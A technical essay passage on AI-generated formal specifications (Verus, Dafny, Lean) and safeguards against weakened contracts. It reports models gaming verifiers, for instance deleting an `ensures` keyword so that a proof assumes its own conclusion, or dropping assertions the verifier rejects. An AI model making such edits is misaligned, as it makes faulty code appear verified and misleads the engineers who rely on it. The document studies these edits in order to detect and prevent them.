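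Researchers could test the effect of training directly by giving the same rejected drafts to a model before training, after training on passes alone, and after training on a reward that includes specification strength. Comparing the sacrifice rates would show whether training changed how the model responds to a rejection. Researchers would also have to check which needed assertions appear in the model's first drafts, because a model that has learned never to write A2 can't delete it later. Its sacrifice rate could therefore fall while its specifications became weaker.

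## What does a lost assertion cost, and which safeguards keep it?

A lost assertion does no harm until someone relies on the weakened specification, for example by accepting any program that verifies against it. Each safeguard against the loss needs something that a simple repair loop lacks, such as a trusted specification, a set of correct answers or a careful reader.

### Programs written for a weakened contract

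In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, a paper for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, Adarsh Agrawal measured the effect of losing an assertion by removing or loosening one postcondition in each of 16 Verus programming tasks. No model made these changes, so the experiment does not show how often models make them.

Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote three programs for each weakened contract, 48 in all. Of these, 42 verified, but only 14 still verified after Agrawal restored the missing clause, even though the model had received the English task and some test cases along with the contract.

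Some of the other 28 programs may be correct but unproved, and Agrawal doesn't report how many returned wrong outputs. But when the model worked from the full contract, 44 of 48 programs verified, so the restored clauses were generally not too hard to prove.

Losing one of several clauses was no safer than losing all of them. On five tasks, the weakened contract still constrained the output, and 1 of 15 programs met the full contract. On seven others, it no longer constrained the output, and 10 of 21 programs met the full contract. The remaining clauses therefore gave little protection, but the tasks differ in difficulty, so this comparison can't show that a partial contract misleads a model more than an empty one.

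### Certifying a witness

In the main experiment, Agrawal studies how to find such gaps. Models work on 12 of the 16 tasks and search for a witness, a wrong program that the weakened contract accepts. A candidate counts only if it passes four gates, and the table shows why each is necessary.

| Gate | What would slip through without it |
|---|---|
| The program verifies under the weakened contract | A wrong program that the contract already rejects |
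| It no longer verifies when the missing clause is restored | A program that is wrong for a reason unrelated to that clause |
| It compiles and runs | An expression whose behaviour nobody can observe |
| It gives a wrong answer on at least one official test | A correct program that the verifier cannot prove |

If `Max` has lost A2, a program that returns the maximum plus one passes all four.

In one of Agrawal's tasks, the program takes a year and must return the next year whose four digits are all different. For 1987, the right answer is 2013. If the specification no longer required the smallest such year, a model could satisfy it with a program that returns 9876 for every input.

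Applying the gates requires the missing clause and a set of correct answers, which an engineer with an incomplete specification usually does not have. In a revision loop, if a model deletes A2, the previous draft still contains it, so the loop could run the second gate without a reference specification. The last gate would still require tests with correct answers.

### Why feedback reduced the number of witnesses

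Four models searched for witnesses: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. Each had three episodes per task, for a total of 144 episodes per search method. Each episode allowed three calls, and a fixed ranking then chose the most promising of the three candidates for certification.

| Search method | Episodes with a certified witness |
|---|---|
| Three independent calls without feedback | 85 (59.0%) |
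| Revisions with uninformative feedback | 71 (49.3%) |
| Revisions with real feedback | 39 (27.1%) |
| Revisions based on the model's own assessment | 34 (23.6%) |

Real feedback gave the model results from the compiler, the verifier and the visible tests. Uninformative feedback used the same prompt and showed the model its previous candidate, but marked every result "not evaluated". The earlier experiments on revision loops lack this kind of control. Of the 31.9-percentage-point gap between independent calls and real feedback, about 22 points are associated with the content of the feedback and about 10 with revising an old candidate instead of starting afresh.

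Agrawal explains the effect as a conflict of objectives. In ordinary programming, the model uses a failed test to decide what to repair. Here it has to find a program that fails the tests, so repairing the program removes the failure it needs. The drop occurred even though the model was asked for a wrong program in every round and advised to keep a failure that the contract allowed.

The word "erases" in the title may be too strong. The first call used the same prompt under every method. In the independent search, that call alone produced a witness in 26.4% of episodes, compared with 27.1% for the whole loop with real feedback. Since the ranking could pick a candidate from any of the three calls, feedback probably wasted the later calls more often than it destroyed a witness from an earlier one.

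Syntax errors explain a small part of the result. They occurred in 49 episodes with real feedback and 15 with independent calls. After automatic syntax repair, the gap was still 27.1 points. The experiment can't separate the effects of compiler, verifier and test results, because the model received them all together.

Independent calls did better on 11 of the 12 tasks and with all four models. The five tasks that kept some clause about the output most resemble `Max` without A2, and the gap on those was 38.3 points. A preliminary extension to eight more tasks gave similar results, 51.0% against 21.9%.

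The effect did not appear in the other languages that Agrawal tried. In Dafny, the strongest models found nearly all the witnesses with or without feedback, and a Qwen model did slightly better with it (23 of 24 against 21 of 24). In Lean, the loop with feedback succeeded in 14 of 48 cases and independent calls in 12. These differences are too small to show that feedback helps, but they don't support the idea that the effect is general. All the Verus programs were single expressions without loops, so the missing invariants that matter in `Max` did not affect the results.

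### Repairing the contract

A witness is useful if it helps someone restore the missing clause. Agrawal gave a model the weakened contract, a witness, and a test showing the expected and actual output, and asked it to strengthen the contract minimally. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote programs for the repaired contracts.

| Contract | Successful programs, of 48 |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 14 |
| Repaired with a candidate from the feedback loop | 30 |
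| Repaired with a witness from independent calls | 37 |
| Repaired with a witness from a second run of independent calls | 39 |
| Full contract | 44 |

The two runs of independent calls used identical prompts, so the difference between 37 and 39 means little. Both did better than the feedback loop, but on three tasks the loop had found at most one certified witness, and the repair used its best candidate even if that candidate had failed a gate.

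A more important omission is that nobody tested whether the model could strengthen the contract without a witness. The repair prompt also contained the English task and the expected output, which may have been enough to suggest the missing clause. The results therefore show that models can repair most of these contracts, but not how much the witness contributed.

### Forbidding changes to the specification

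The most direct way to keep an assertion is to reject any output that changes it. *DafnyPro* does this with Dafny's own parser. The model returns a whole annotated program, and the tool strips out the annotations the model added. The attempt fails unless the result is identical to the original program, including its specification. The paper reports that earlier, improvised checks missed some changes, which made published success rates too high.

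Deleting other clauses is much safer when the postcondition cannot be changed. If the verifier cannot prove an invariant, *DafnyPro* removes it and tries to prove the postcondition without it. If that proof fails, the tool puts the invariant back and asks the model for another attempt. This step improved results on DafnyBench, a benchmark of 782 programs, by about 3%.

In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) used models to generate millions of verified Verus programs as training data. They found that smaller models in particular cheated, most commonly by changing the specification. In their example, a model had to prove that a set of natural numbers is finite and has a given size. It deleted the keyword `ensures`, which made both postconditions part of the precondition, so the proof was trivial because it assumed its own conclusion. A text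 search for the two clauses might miss this edit, because both were still there word for word.

Their check parses the original program and the model's output, computes a hash of each function's specification from its syntax tree, and rejects the output if any hash has changed. They warn that without such filtering, a model trained on its own outputs cheats more and more. They give no rates for this increase or for the specification edits.

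The meaning of a clause can also change while its text stays the same. If A2 were written as `Occurs(m, a)`, a model could redefine `Occurs` so that it is always true. The check that *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) used for proofs about distributed systems covers this case because it compares the definitions behind a specification as well as its clauses. It also rejects new statements that make the verifier accept a fact without proof.

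Even a perfect difference check preserves only what the specification already contains. In one case, the model had to prove that a protocol for electing a leader among a group of computers never allows two leaders in the same term. It eventually did, but the description of the protocol contained a mistake that prevented any computer in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate. The property held because no election could take place.

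Strelbytska and colleagues screened for specifications that require no work by setting aside translations that Verus could verify with an empty proof, which they labelled trivial or vacuous. A fixed program produced 145 of these among 6,070 translations, and a language model produced 1,235 among the 13,608 it classified as provable. Some may state real properties that are easy to prove. The test takes little effort and would catch `ensures true`, but not a specification that keeps A1 and drops A2.

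All three safeguards suit tasks in which someone else supplies the specification. When the model writes it, the loop has no trustworthy version to compare against at the start. The loop could freeze the model's first draft, but that would keep A4 as well as A2, so the correct method would never verify.

### Checking strength after verification

A clause that nobody wrote needs a different safeguard. *SpecAgent*, whose critique step looks for weak or missing properties, supports this step with a mechanical test. Once a specification for a function f has passed the verifier, the tool writes a short program that calls f twice with the same input:

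```
m := f(x)
n := f(x)
assert m == n
```

The verifier has to prove the assertion from the specification alone, which it can do for `Max` with A1 and A2. A1 guarantees that m is at least as large as every element, and A2 guarantees that n is one of the elements, so m ≥ n. Swapping m and n gives n ≥ m, so the two are equal. With A1 alone the proof fails, because the specification allows `Max([2, 5])` to return 5 in one call and 6 in the other. The critique step then receives the failed proof as evidence and can send the specification back for strengthening.

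This test needs no reference specification and no mutants, but it checks only whether the specification determines a single answer, not whether that answer is right. A specification that wrongly requires the method to return the first element of the array would pass. Because *SpecAgent* derives its specifications from the code, a faulty program could lead it to produce such a specification. The test also misses narrowed preconditions, since it calls the function only on inputs that the specification allows. Finally, it flags some correct specifications, such as one that lets a method return either position of a maximum that occurs twice.

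On 50 programs from real software projects, *SpecAgent* with DeepSeek-V4 covered 89% of the clauses in the reference specifications, compared with 74% for an earlier tool, SpecGen. Planning, retrieval of examples and a more flexible repair step also contributed, so this result doesn't measure the effect of the strength check alone. A weak specification can also still get through, because the system returns whatever specification it has after ten agent calls.

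Other revision loops described earlier penalise weak specifications, using test assertions that Dafny must prove, tests traced to individual requirements, or a mutation test that excludes many tautologies. These loops protect a clause only if some test depends on it.

### Giving the specification to a different model

A model that writes both the specification and the code can make its task easier by writing a weaker specification. A separate model can write the specification instead, but this removes the incentive only if that model gains nothing when the code passes.

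Having one model write the specification and another write the code does not remove mistakes that both models make. Suppose the method should return the largest number in an array, and both models assume that the array contains only positive numbers. One writes a precondition requiring this, and the other writes a loop that starts from 0 and keeps the largest value so far. The method verifies, and neither model had any reason to cheat, but on [-1] the method returns 0 instead of -1. Models trained on similar data may share many such assumptions.

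A second model can also serve as a sceptical reviewer. In the leader-election example, the model assigned to prove the property first claimed that it was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A separate session, started without the earlier conversation, retraced the steps and found that the first was impossible. The first model then proved the property. Without the reviewer, the system would have recorded a true property as false. Strelbytska and colleagues still say that their system cannot reliably tell false statements from true ones that are hard to prove.

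### Human review

A person who reads the final specification might notice what is wrong with it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an English description and a postcondition from the dataset of Endres and colleagues. They had to assume the code was right and decide whether the postcondition was correct, meaning it never fails on a right output.

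The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted their accuracy. They spent 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an assertion and 123 seconds when they rightly rejected one.

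"Incorrect" here means invalid, like A4. In a second question, participants rated how completely each postcondition described the function, which gives evidence about missing clauses. For correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of mutants that each one exposed and found a correlation of 0.18. They conclude that programmers can distinguish stronger specifications from weaker ones. The relationship is statistically clear, but it is far too weak for a reviewer's rating to show whether a particular clause is missing.

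In one of the study's examples, a function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The correct postcondition requires that every returned element occur in both lists and that the result be sorted and free of duplicates. 92% of participants accepted it, which was the right answer to the question they were asked. But a function that always returns an empty list would also satisfy the postcondition.

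Guarded clauses, which are assertions that contain an implication, can hide a weakening. Participants also judged them somewhat less accurately than other assertions, although the analysis was exploratory and the result was of borderline statistical significance.

English comments that matched the assertion exactly brought no significant improvement over no comment. Comments that left out part of the assertion lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and participants who saw them were more confident than those who saw no comment. A tool that translates specifications into English for human readers therefore has to be reliable, because an incomplete translation may be worse than none.

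The experiment doesn't show how well people notice a deletion, because participants saw only one version of each postcondition. Listing the clauses that a revision removed could make deletions much easier to notice. Think-aloud sessions with ten other programmers give some reason to expect this. For nearly all the postconditions that people usually judged correctly, every participant compared clauses one by one. One participant who did this noticed that an assertion was missing the requirement that all inputs be integers. When participants relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

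### What each safeguard does in the `Max` loop

The following table applies three of the mechanical safeguards to `Max`. The entries follow from how the safeguards work and are not experimental results.

| Event | Difference check against the starting specification | Calling the method twice | Search for a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deletes A2 | Blocks the edit | Reports a gap | Can find "maximum plus one" |
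| The model requires all elements to be positive | Blocks the edit | Reports nothing | Can find a wrong program, if a test contains only negative numbers |
| Nobody ever wrote A2 | Reports nothing | Reports a gap | Can find a wrong program, but has no clause to restore |
| The starting specification contains A4 | Keeps A4, so the correct method never passes | Does not run, because verification fails | Reports nothing, because A4 is too strict and not too weak |

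The last row shows why a loop can't simply forbid deletion. It has to allow A4 to be deleted but keep A2, although the verifier rejects both.

### A policy for rejected clauses

One possible policy is to let the model mark a rejected clause as unproved, but not delete it unless a counterexample shows that it is false. For the `Max` loop, this could work as follows:

1. **Keep a record.** A program outside the model's control stores every postcondition the model has proposed and compares each new draft with this record.

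2. **Leave proof work unrestricted.** The model may add, change or delete loop invariants and other hints for the verifier.

3. **Mark what remains unproved.** If the verifier still rejects a clause, the clause stays in the specification with the label "unproved". The verifier may not use it when it checks a caller.

4. **Require a counterexample for deletion.** To delete or loosen a clause, the model must give an input that the requirement allows and a right output that violates the clause. A clause that the remaining ones imply needs no counterexample.

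5. **Treat a narrower precondition as a loosening of every clause.** Someone who knows the requirement must confirm that it does not cover the excluded inputs.

In one version of the draft from the earlier example, all four assertions are present but the third loop invariant is missing. The verifier rejects A2 and A4, and the model tries to delete A2, A3 and A4.

| Clause | Response to the deletion | Reason |
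|---|---|---|
| A2: occurs in the array | Refused, and the clause becomes "unproved" | No array has a maximum that is not one of its elements |
| A3: at least the first element | Allowed | A1 implies it |
| A4: positive | Allowed | For [-1], the right output is -1 |

The model can now add the missing invariant, after which the verifier proves A2 and the label disappears. If the model never finds the invariant, the loop ends with A1 proved and A2 unproved. RULER can also stop while verification still fails, but a model acting as judge decides whether it does.

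The right output in a counterexample must come from a test suite, a trusted implementation or a person, not from the program under test. Otherwise the model could use the faulty `Max` that stops its loop one element early to refute A1. A person would have to judge whether -1 is the maximum of [-1], which is probably easier than judging whether a quantified formula is correct.

Someone also has to check that the precondition allows the input. A model could offer the empty array as a counterexample to A2, since no result can occur in it. But the precondition excludes the empty array, so the counterexample fails, much like the impossible first step in the leader-election example.

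The policy protects only clauses that the model has written at least once, so the loop still needs a strength check for those it never wrote. The policy could also make such omissions more common, because a model that expects trouble with A2 can leave A2 out of the first draft. A loop that rewards results should therefore give more credit for a clause that is neither proved nor refuted than for a missing one. That might encourage models to add clauses that are of little use and hard to prove or refute.

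Deleting an assertion because of a valid counterexample can also remove too much, as in the earlier case where the model writes A1 with `<` instead of `<=`. The loop should therefore require a replacement that allows the counterexample and still expresses the same part of the requirement.

Some clauses will stay in the specification unproved, either because they are false and nobody finds a counterexample or because they are true and nobody finds a proof. Engineers can still run these clauses as checks during testing. For example, a program that returns the maximum plus one would violate A2 on the input [2, 5], even if no verifier had proved A2 for the original code.
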